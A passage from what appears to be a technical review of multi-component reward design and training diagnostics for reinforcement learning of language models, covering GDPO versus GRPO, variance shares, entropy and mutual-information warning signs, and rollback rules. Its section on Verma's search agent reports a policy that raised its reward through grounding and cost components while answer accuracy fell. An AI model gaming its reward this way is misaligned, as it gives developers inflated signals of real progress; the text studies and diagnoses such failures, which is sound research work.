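where $w_k$ is the component's weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so the batch mean is zero too, and the last step just divides everything by one common number. This stops the advantages from growing as developers add components. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

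In the example with two outputs, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of ±1.4142 before the last step, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also give totals of 0 and 2 twice the advantages, ±1 instead of ±0.5. The two approaches differ only when there are more than two outputs. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce and found far more under GDPO. That is weak evidence by itself, because adding random noise to the advantages would also raise the count.

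The example with three outputs does little to support GDPO. The first component gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. The paper presents these non-zero values as information that GDPO preserves, but at equal weights they cancel, so GDPO's update is also zero. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same total for every output, because any rise in one reward is then matched by an equal fall in the other.

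GDPO can separate outputs with tied totals when the rewards have different standard deviations. If four outputs score (1, 0, 0, 0) on one reward and (0, 1, 1, 0) on another, the first three have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the first output an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37. The first output gets more because fewer outputs earned the first reward, which gives that reward a smaller standard deviation.

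In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same normalisation to image captions, which judges scored for correctness, coverage and language, and report that it worked better than GRPO. Two captions in one of their illustrations score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two components. If we add a third that scores (0.90, 0.10), the totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. GRPO magnifies the difference of 0.05 into advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. Under GDPO, before the batch step, all three advantages are within 0.01 of zero, because each caption's strength on one component offsets its weakness on the other. GDPO's advantages are probably better here, since a difference of 0.05 may well be grading noise.

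### Tools, mathematics and code

In the first of their three experiments, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. The figures below are averages over five training runs per method for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

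| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

In the run without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the correctness reward rose about as high as under GDPO, but the policy never learned the format. The likely reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so a difference in format is small in the undivided sum. GRPO's division magnifies that difference whenever the tool calls in a group are equally good. Dropping the division helped with a single noisy reward model, but when reward components have different scales, it can keep the policy from learning the smaller one.

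For mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 500 steps, reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under either method, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered under both, but after about 400 steps it began to decline under GRPO, while it kept improving under GDPO. From then on, the longest response in each batch also grew sharply under GRPO, although the mean length reward stayed almost perfect. A problem in only a few outputs can therefore be hidden in a component's mean as well as in the total.

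On the AIME competition problems, this model scored 29.8 per cent before training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. GDPO also cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. The evidence on length is convincing, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because the mathematics comparison appears to rest on one training run per method.

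The coding experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters. With rewards for the share of tests passed and for length, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, though GDPO's code still had fewer errors and stayed within the length limit more often. The third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks and raised GRPO's on three. These differences may be due to chance, but they would also make sense if each added reward reduces the influence of correctness.

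### Why a smaller weight may change little

Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by giving the length reward a smaller weight. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever its weight. This slightly overstates their result, since a small enough weight did work.

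A reward's weight can cancel completely under GRPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its scale, including its weight.

This cannot be the full explanation, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising, and the weight had little effect there too. A more general reason is that a weight matters only where the two goals conflict. If the model can shorten most answers without making them wrong, any positive weight will eventually lead it to do so.

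Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This has the same effect as multiplying the two rewards, as in self-play with the Guide. Under GDPO it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4. Part of the gain came from a looser length limit in practice, since the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

### How much of the update each component determines

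A weight states how much a developer wants a component to count. How much it actually counts depends on how it varies within groups, and on whether it varies with or against the other components. For a total $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sum_k w_k^2\operatorname{Var}(r_k)+2\sum_{k<l}w_kw_l\operatorname{Cov}(r_k,r_l)$$

Splitting each covariance evenly between its two components gives component $k$ a share of

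$$s_k=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_kr_k,R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 1, and some can be negative. Here is a group of four outputs with three components, each with weight 1. The behaviour component stands for points an agent collects for things like citing its sources.

| Output | Correctness | Behaviour | Format | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
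| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | |
| Share of the total's variance | 0% | 100% | 0% | | |

The covariance between correctness and behaviour is −0.25, so the total's variance is $0.25+0.50-0.50=0.25$. Correctness contributes its own variance of 0.25 plus the covariance of −0.25, so its net contribution is zero. This is consistent with the advantages, since one correct output gets 1 and the other gets −1. Yet correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in this group, which would look healthy in a log. A calculation that ignored the covariance would attribute a third of the variance to correctness.

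The shares can also help predict how each component's mean will change during training. If a policy could move probability freely among the sampled outputs, a small update would change each component's mean in proportion to that component's covariance with the total. A negative share for a positively weighted component therefore suggests that its mean may soon fall. This prediction can fail because a language model cannot move probability so freely.

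GDPO normalises both components to a variance of 1, so by the same calculation each determines exactly half of the group's update at equal weights. In the table, GDPO would raise correctness's share of the update from zero to half. The advantages would be −0.41, 1, 0.41 and −1, and the correct outputs would gain on balance.

But GDPO also gives a half share to a component that hardly varies. Suppose a program marks four answers 1, 0, 1 and 0 for correctness, and a nearly saturated judge scores them 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. Under GRPO on the sum, the judge's share is about −1 per cent and the update follows correctness. Under GDPO, the advantages are −0.41, −1, 1 and 0.41. The first answer is correct but becomes less likely, and the fourth is wrong but becomes more likely, because of differences of 0.01 in the judge's scores. Setting a minimum of 0.1 for each component's standard deviation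 would prevent this, giving advantages of 0.9, −1, 1 and −0.9. Liu and colleagues used programs to compute their rewards, so GDPO had no grading noise of this sort to magnify.

### What to log for each component

| Quantity | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Mean | A component that falls while the total rises |
| Average standard deviation within groups | A component on which outputs have stopped differing |
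| Share of groups with zero spread | Saturation that the average standard deviation hides |
| Share of the total's variance, with covariances | A component that varies but has little influence, or is losing out to another |

To get shares for a whole batch, one calculates the covariances within each group, averages them over groups, and then divides. GRPO rescales every group, so it may be better there to calculate the shares within each group and then average them, leaving out groups whose totals are all equal.

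Hugging Face's TRL library logs each reward function separately, but anyone using the logged spread of one component should check whether the code measures it within groups or over the whole batch. Saving the raw scores is safest. Verma recommends storing each output with its total, its component scores and the version of the reward code, so that a developer can recalculate anything later. These records also let developers find the component at fault after a model is released, as OpenAI has had to do.

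### A total that rises after two components have saturated

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) published a separate curve for each component of the reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers and gave it a search tool to find related work. Programs scored the format, the number of tool calls, the consistency of the citations and whether each reference matched a paper the model had retrieved. The fifth component was a learned reward, POLAR-7B, which compared the model's review with a human review of the same paper.

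| Component | Before training | End of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| Tool use | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Citation consistency | −0.93 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| References that match retrieved papers | −0.82 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| Similarity to a human review (learned) | −0.46 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 | 3.92 |

The learned component's values here come from applying the paper's formula, $2\tanh(s/10)$, to its average raw score $s$. Format and tool use reached their maximum within about 100 steps, and citation consistency levelled off at about the same time. The total kept rising until around step 800, though much more slowly, because the other two components were still improving. The total alone does not show that two of the five components had stopped contributing to the advantages.

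The total also doesn't show what improved. Only 7 per cent of its rise came from the one component that measures the substance of a review, and most of the rest came from citations. The averages suggest that a review scores 1 when all its references are genuine and −1 otherwise. If so, the share of reviews with only genuine references rose from about 9 to 93 per cent, which is a real achievement but a different one from writing more perceptive criticism.

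Human raters saw a much smaller change. They preferred the untrained model's reviews to human ones in 80 per cent of comparisons and the trained model's in 85 per cent. All the published rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 comparisons per system. If so, the gain is a single comparison. The raters also preferred GPT-5.2's reviews in 90 per cent of comparisons, even though many of those reviews failed the reference check, so they may have paid little attention to references.

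Su and colleagues argue for keeping the saturated components because the model could quickly lose its format and its ability to call tools without them. They may be right, since a flat component can act as a constraint, as the Guide did.

### A search agent that collected the wrong points

In the reward for reviews, all the components improved together. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward also had five parts, but these conflicted. The agent answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. It earned F1, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, and a grounding reward for using words from the retrieved passages. It lost points for each tool call, for repeated queries and for malformed calls. Because the reward was a weighted sum, the agent could raise the total through the other four parts without answering correctly.

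At step 500, the agent gave the exact answer to about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to 88 per cent, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit. Accuracy was still good at step 500 and had dropped by step 1,000, so the book is imprecise where it speaks of a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A held-out test could have given a warning hundreds of steps before the first collapse.

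Verma describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but the table in the same chapter shows about one query per question at step 1,000. The table fits the reward better, since the reward deducted points for every tool call. An agent that searches once and repeats words from the result gets a high grounding score with only one deduction, but it will fail many questions that need two searches.

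The size of the fall is uncertain. Two later evaluations of another checkpoint of this agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma has not been able to reconcile them. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, so the fall is good evidence only if those two scores came from the same evaluation procedure.

Verma's remedy was to make the other parts depend on correctness:

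$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,\text{grounding}-w_c\,\text{cost}-w_r\,\text{redundancy}-w_a\,\text{invalid actions}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F_1=0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. In the example of four outputs, even a simpler rule that pays behaviour points only for correct answers would raise the share of correctness from zero to 55 per cent.

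When the answer is wrong, the formula cancels penalties as well as rewards, so a series of malformed and repeated searches goes unpenalized. In a later chapter, on agents that fill in web forms, Verma always applies the penalties for invalid actions and loops, which seems the better design. Verma also warns that if the policy almost never answers correctly, the formula cancels nearly all of its rewards and leaves it nothing to learn from.

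The comparison between the two rewards only weakly supports the gate. A run without the gate survived but did worse. Of three planned runs that each removed one component, one ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused another at about step 250, and the third had not started.

### Why normalising the components failed here

Verma then tried normalising the five parts separately, in a method called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. The book distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, though the central step is the same. None of the four versions beat the gated sum. The first failed, the second was unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

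Verma calls this a consistent negative result, which is too strong, because a run that ends for lack of memory is little evidence about the method, and the book lists no best score for the first two versions. The book gives two reasons for the result. The stronger is that normalising removes the dominance of correctness, which follows from the formulas. With five uncorrelated parts at equal weights, correctness determines a fifth of the update, however trivial the other four are. The other reason is that the parts are correlated, so their normalised advantages partly cancel, but correlated parts can also cancel in an ordinary sum, as correctness and behaviour did in the example.

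This also helps reconcile the two results. Liu and colleagues normalised two or three rewards, each wanted for its own sake, and their advantage in pass rate disappeared when they added the third. Verma normalised five rewards, one for the goal itself and four to help reach it. In both projects, making the easier rewards conditional on correctness helped.

All of these rewards except Ye and colleagues' judge scores and POLAR come from programs. The models in the experiments by Verma and by Liu and colleagues are small, and many of the runs used a single random seed. Verma gives a formula for how many runs per method it takes to detect a difference $\Delta$ with 80 per cent probability when runs vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

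$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Verma measured a spread of about 5 points between runs. With that spread, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. Detecting GDPO's 6.3-point lead over GRPO on AIME would take about ten runs per method if those runs varied as much.

### Thresholds for a dashboard

Verma drew up a set of early warnings from these failures. In Verma's experience, they appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma proposes an alarm when token entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or when KL divergence from the starting model rises above about 0.5. Verma also clips the gradient norm at 1.0 and checks whether the reward's standard deviation is falling towards zero and whether format errors are becoming more frequent. In the failed runs with normalised components, the number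 of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell, so Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. These thresholds are meant as starting points for developers to adjust on their own runs.

Verma's automatic monitor stops a run for collapse only when entropy is low, the spread of rewards is low and held-out accuracy has stopped improving. Low entropy alone triggers just a warning and a saved checkpoint, so a run that is merely becoming more decisive can continue. The collapse rule probably would not have stopped the search agent at step 1,000, when its reward was still rising, unless its entropy and reward spread had also fallen. The book has a separate rule for that case, which is to stop and examine the components if the reward climbs while held-out accuracy falls.

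## Entropy as a warning sign in agent training

Verma's entropy threshold comes from the failures of one search agent. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for warning signs on four tasks: choosing between two options with random payoffs (a bandit problem), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), crossing slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and buying products on a simulated shopping site. Programs computed all the rewards. For the first three tasks, the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 attempts from each of 8 starting positions.

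Performance on the bandit and Sokoban tasks improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the model reasoned about the bandit options in varied ways, but later it repeated a few fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues named this failure the Echo Trap. Over 200 steps, the average length of the model's reasoning also fell, from 66 to 18 tokens on the bandit task and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban.

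The spread of rewards within groups often fell before the mean reward did. These are the approximate steps for the PPO runs:

| Task | Reward spread | Mean reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point at 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls at 10 | Falls at 10 | 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |

The spread provided about 50 steps' warning on two tasks and none in Sokoban. Even the warning on the bandit task was ambiguous, because the mean reward kept rising for those 50 steps, and a developer who stopped training at step 70 would have missed that improvement. Three runs are also too few to show how often the spread falls in a run that stays healthy.

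Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily in a healthy run of GRPO on Frozen Lake. When GRPO collapsed on the bandit and Sokoban tasks, entropy rose quickly or moved erratically, so an alarm triggered only by low entropy could have missed both failures.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the prompt

Repetition does not always lower entropy. A Sokoban agent might have twenty ways of writing that it should push the box towards the target, and use all twenty on every board. *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, introduces the name "template collapse" for this and explains it with an identity from information theory:

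$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$X$ is the prompt, meaning everything the model has read when it starts to reason, and $Z$ is the reasoning it then writes. $H(Z)$ measures the variety of reasoning across all prompts. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the average variety of reasoning for a single prompt, which logged policy entropy approximates. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about its prompt.

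Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and a policy has four equally likely texts for each, with no text shared between prompts. There are 16 texts in total, so $H(Z)=\log 16\approx2.77$. Each prompt has four, so $H(Z\mid X)=\log4\approx1.39$, and the mutual information is the difference, 1.39. Now suppose the policy uses the same four texts for every prompt. $H(Z\mid X)$ is still 1.39, so the entropy log would be the same, but $H(Z)$ has also fallen to 1.39 and the mutual information is zero.

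A logged entropy of zero is also ambiguous. Conditional entropy is zero both for a policy that writes one fixed text suited to each prompt and for a policy that writes the same text for every prompt, but mutual information is 1.39 in the first case and zero in the second.

### Scoring each text under every prompt

There are too many possible texts to calculate mutual information exactly, so the *RAGEN-2* researchers estimate it from a training batch. Take $P$ prompts with $G$ texts each. For text $k$ written for prompt $i$, the policy calculates the log-probability it would give that text under every prompt $j$ in the batch:

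$$L_{i,k,j}=\log\pi_\theta(z_{i,k}\mid x_j)$$

The estimate is the average difference between a text's log-probability under its own prompt and under a random prompt from the batch, per token:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|z_{i,k}|}\Big(L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac1P\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)$$

For example, a text might have a log-probability of −40 under its own prompt and −45 under each of three others. The log of the average of the four probabilities is about −41.37, so the difference is 1.37, close to the maximum of $\log 4$. A template with a log-probability of −40 under all four prompts would have a difference of zero.

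A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of texts that are most probable under their own prompt. Under complete template collapse, it falls to chance, which is 1.56 per cent with 64 prompts and 12.5 per cent with 8. Neither measure needs a second model or new outputs, but both need extra scoring. A batch of 8 prompts with 16 texts each requires 1,024 log-probabilities instead of the usual 128.

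In these runs, the per-token estimate can rise because reasoning gets shorter, even if the texts are no easier to match to their prompts. The difference for a whole text is at most $\log P$, so the per-token figure is at most $\log P$ divided by the text's length. When reasoning shrank from 300 tokens to 90 in Sokoban, this ceiling more than tripled. Retrieval accuracy and the per-text difference do not have this problem.

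High mutual information doesn't mean that the reasoning is good, because a model that copies out the puzzle and then writes a standard paragraph would score very well. Low values are more informative and can reveal problems that simpler checks miss. Some runs in *RAGEN-2* had low mutual information even though nearly all their outputs followed the required format.

### Reward spread and input dependence

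To find out why templates take over, *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance. In each bucket, it measured the gradient from the reward and the gradient from the regularisers, which are the KL penalty and a bonus for high entropy. The reward gradient grew with reward variance, while the regulariser gradient stayed flat.

A bound on the reward's part supports the pattern:

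$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\|^2}$$

This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and sharpens the simple estimate that the gradient is at most proportional to the reward's standard deviation. If the second square root equals 1 and the regularisers' gradient has length 0.1, the regularisers supply at least 9 per cent of the sum of the two gradients' lengths when the reward's standard deviation is 1, and at least 91 per cent when it is 0.01.

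The paper describes the reward's gradient in the lowest bucket inconsistently, as nearly zero in one place and as substantial but almost uninformative in another. The second description would fit GRPO, which magnifies small differences.

A more direct test was to train four Sokoban agents, each on only a quarter of every batch's prompts, chosen by reward variance.

| Prompts used | Variance range | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
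|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information fell from row to row. The paper describes success as doing the same, which is not quite right, but success did differ widely between the two halves of the table. Entropy was similar in the lowest and highest quarters, so it would not have distinguished a useful training set from a useless one.

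Solving a Sokoban puzzle earns about 10 points, so one success in sixteen attempts gives a variance of about 6, while sixteen similar failures give almost none. The top quarter probably contained puzzles the agent occasionally solved, and the bottom half probably contained puzzles it never solved. The experiment may therefore largely show that an agent learns little from problems it always fails, which is true but more familiar than the paper's account of template collapse.

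In that account, the regularisers erase the differences between prompts when the reward is too weak to maintain them. The evidence for this is mixed. An entropy bonus could erase them, because the change in mutual information equals the change in $H(Z)$ minus the change in $H(Z\mid X)$, and the bonus directly raises only $H(Z\mid X)$. The KL penalty is a less likely cause, since it pulls the policy towards a starting model whose reasoning also depends on the prompt. The paper proves that a policy close enough to the starting model has similar mutual information. In its training curves, runs with KL or entropy regularisation as the intervention kept their mutual information, while the baseline without filtering lost it.

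### Training only on prompts with enough spread

To fix this, *RAGEN-2* proposes leaving low-variance prompts out of each update. The method ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two make up 90 per cent and the other six drop out. In Sokoban, this rule kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average and cut the time per step by about a quarter.

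Wang and colleagues had used a simpler filter that keeps a fixed share of prompts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75 per cent delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. The benefit was modest with GRPO. Because the share is fixed, the filter still admits uninformative prompts late in training, when few useful ones remain.

In *RAGEN-2*, the variance-based rule raised the average success rate in all eleven combinations of algorithm, model and input type. Success rose in 30 of the 40 individual comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent on Frozen Lake, but hardly changed on two arithmetic tasks that the model already did well.

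These are peak scores, and the runs vary a lot. Similar Sokoban runs elsewhere in the paper reached 12.9 to 17 per cent without the filter and 23.6 to 38 per cent with it. The filter therefore clearly improves Sokoban scores, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Filtering lowered GRPO's success on Frozen Lake by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another. The prompts had similar variances, so the filter also discarded useful data. The researchers suggest dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean before using the filter. This ratio was 0.33 in the failed case and above 1.1 in two successful ones. The check is sensible, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

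They also made the ice on Frozen Lake more slippery, which made the results of the agent's moves more random. The filter's advantage lasted until about half the movement was random and disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent. Random results also create variance, which the filter cannot distinguish from variance caused by better and worse decisions.

### Expected spread under a pass-or-fail reward

When a reward is 0 or 1, the success rate alone determines the expected variance within a group. If a share $\bar r$ of a group's $g$ outputs pass, the variance is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. With a success probability of $p$ on each independent attempt, $\mathbb{E}[\bar r]=p$ and $\mathbb{E}[\bar r^2]=p^2+p(1-p)/g$, so

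$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{\text{group}}]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{g}=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

Aphale and Liu (2026) used this formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* to study a coding model whose success rate had dropped to 2 per cent. With eight attempts in each group, the expected variance is $0.02\times0.98\times7/8\approx0.0172$, compared with 0.219 at a success rate of one half. About 85 per cent of the groups contain no success and have zero variance, and most of the rest contain exactly one success and have a variance of 0.109.

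A success rate of 98 per cent also gives 0.0172. The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If half the prompts have $p=0$ and half have $p=1$, the average success rate is one half, but every group has zero variance.

Aphale and Liu compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, trained for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through a set of worked solutions, as starting points for reinforcement learning. More passes raised the model's initial success rate from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent but made it a worse starting point. During GRPO, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts peaked at 81 per cent for the least-trained version and 48 per cent for the most-trained one.

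The variance formula explains why the most-trained version had so little to learn from once its success rate had fallen, but not why the rate fell. By the formula, this version started with more variance, 0.133 against 0.112. Its success rate then fell to 8.5 per cent at step 50 of one run and 2.0 per cent at step 200.

### Entropy's record as a predictor

Initial entropy was a better predictor in that experiment. It was 0.227 for the least-trained version and 0.120 for the most-trained, and across 15 runs it had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the best later result. But this pattern did not hold for a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. More supervised training cut that model's entropy from 0.399 to 0.185, yet its results after GRPO hardly changed. Its initial success rate was 35 to 41 per cent, so at most about 3 per cent of its groups should have had attempts that all succeeded or all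 failed.

Aphale and Liu also tried to repair the most-trained Qwen version with label smoothing, a form of supervised training that moves a little probability to every possible token. Making random tokens more likely increases entropy without making better programs more likely. The repair did not help, and this run had the lowest peak of all, 21 per cent.

Entropy also did not predict performance in *RAGEN-2*. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, entropy measures had rank correlations of −0.11 to −0.14 with task success, while the best mutual-information measure reached +0.39. The entropy correlations are so close to zero that they mainly show little relationship with success, although the paper concludes that the relationship runs in the wrong direction.

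A correlation of +0.39 is only moderate, and some of it may come from the filter, which can raise both mutual information and success without one causing the other. Individual runs in the same paper go against the trend. In one set of Sokoban experiments, filtering by length produced the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, but the lowest success, 16 per cent, and the run collapsed. The most successful run, at 45 per cent, had the lowest retrieval accuracy, 0.36. Mutual information is a useful check for template reasoning, but it should not be the basis for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

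Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on mathematics problems, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but still raised accuracy on MATH500 from 48.6 to 61.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 36.0 to 71.0 per cent for the larger. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov achieved the highest average accuracy and finished with one of the lowest entropies.

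Yu and colleagues trained each model once per method, and several of their benchmarks are small. Clip-Cov's lead comes partly from a competition set on which it solved about three more problems than standard GRPO. Noise in the accuracy figures could therefore change the methods' ranking. GTPO's gains are still large enough to show that very low entropy can accompany real improvement.

Very low entropy did harm that did not show up in single-attempt accuracy. With 64 attempts per problem, the smaller GTPO model solved 85.6 per cent of MATH500, while the untrained model solved 92.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern on three of their five mathematics benchmarks, where entropy had little correlation with average accuracy (−0.15 to +0.09) but a positive correlation with the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (+0.46 to +0.59). In coding and instruction following,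 entropy correlated negatively with success in 64 attempts.

### When a fall in entropy is ordinary learning

Training lowers entropy whenever it gives more probability to tokens that were already likely. For a small change $\Delta z(v)$ in the model's raw score for each possible next token $v$, the entropy at that point changes by about

$$\Delta h\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

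Yu and colleagues found that this formula correctly predicted the direction of change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. The formula does not depend on whether the favoured tokens lead to a right answer.

To learn more from entropy, they split it by outcome. If $p$ is the success rate, average token entropy is

$$H_{\text{tok}}=p\,H_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{failure}}$$

Failed solutions had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. A policy's average entropy therefore falls as it succeeds more often, even if neither kind of solution becomes less varied. For example, if entropy is 0.3 in successful solutions and 0.6 in failed ones, raising the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent lowers the average from 0.48 to 0.36.

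Entropy can also fall harmlessly when the policy settles on one way of wording an argument, but losing whole solution methods is more serious. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by method and calculated an effective number of methods, the exponential of the entropy over those groups. This number is 4 for a policy that uses four methods equally, and 1.2 for one that uses a single method 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three 1 per cent. Every trained model lost some variety by this measure, and GTPO lost the most, about 14 to 16 per cent. Models that kept more methods tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but this result is tentative because there were only five or six models of each size.

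To learn from the reward, the policy must still write outputs that deserve different scores. A policy that gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time can have the same entropy as one that gives a particular wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. The first has little left to learn, but the second has almost everything to learn and gets little help from the reward because nearly all its groups are unanimous. In self-play, the Solver's groups also came close to unanimity when its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1.

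A fall in entropy is therefore probably harmless if held-out accuracy is still rising and the policy still finds answers to hard problems when given many attempts. It needs attention if accuracy has stalled well below what the task allows and more and more groups contain only failures. Response length can help too. When the larger Clip-Cov model failed, its accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps, while its responses grew to the length limit and the share with a marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. During that failure, most updates gave the policy no reward variance to learn from.

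### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward stalls

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built a rule of this kind into the training of a research agent that reads images and web pages. The 9-billion-parameter agent could use tools up to 75 times per task, and collecting the outputs for one step took as long as 36 minutes, so a stalled run was expensive. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy, $\bar H$, and of the main score, $\bar a$, at step $u$ with those from $w$ steps earlier:

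$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

Training returns to an earlier checkpoint when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least $\delta_H$ while the score has moved by no more than $\delta_a$. The checkpoint comes from before the fall and also restores the optimiser's state. Training then continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

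The score in the rule is a judge's grade for the final answer, without the bonuses and penalties that make up the rest of the reward. This is a good choice because a bonus for better behaviour could raise the total reward after the answers had stopped improving.

In the published run, Tai and colleagues went back to step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation. This is encouraging, but it is only one resumed run, and it changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate. Scores also depend heavily on the number of tool turns allowed in evaluation. The agent scored 42.3 per cent in validation with 75 turns but 35.7 per cent in the final benchmark with 50, so comparing the two branches is fair only if both had the same limit.

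The rule can also give a false alarm when a policy has mastered its task, since the policy's entropy may fall while its score stays level near the maximum. If the scorer is reliable, requiring the plateau to be well below the best achievable score would reduce that risk. One of the stopping rules in *RAGEN-2* ends a run when reward variance stays below a tenth of its initial value for five iterations, which could also happen when the policy has mastered its task. Neither rule would trigger if the score kept rising while true quality fell. If the reward is the policy's own confidence, falling entropy can itself raise the score.

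### From programs to judges

Programs supplied the rewards in all these experiments except *Long-MDR*, where a judge graded the answers against known correct ones. Results from the program-rewarded experiments need some care before a developer applies them to a learned reward.

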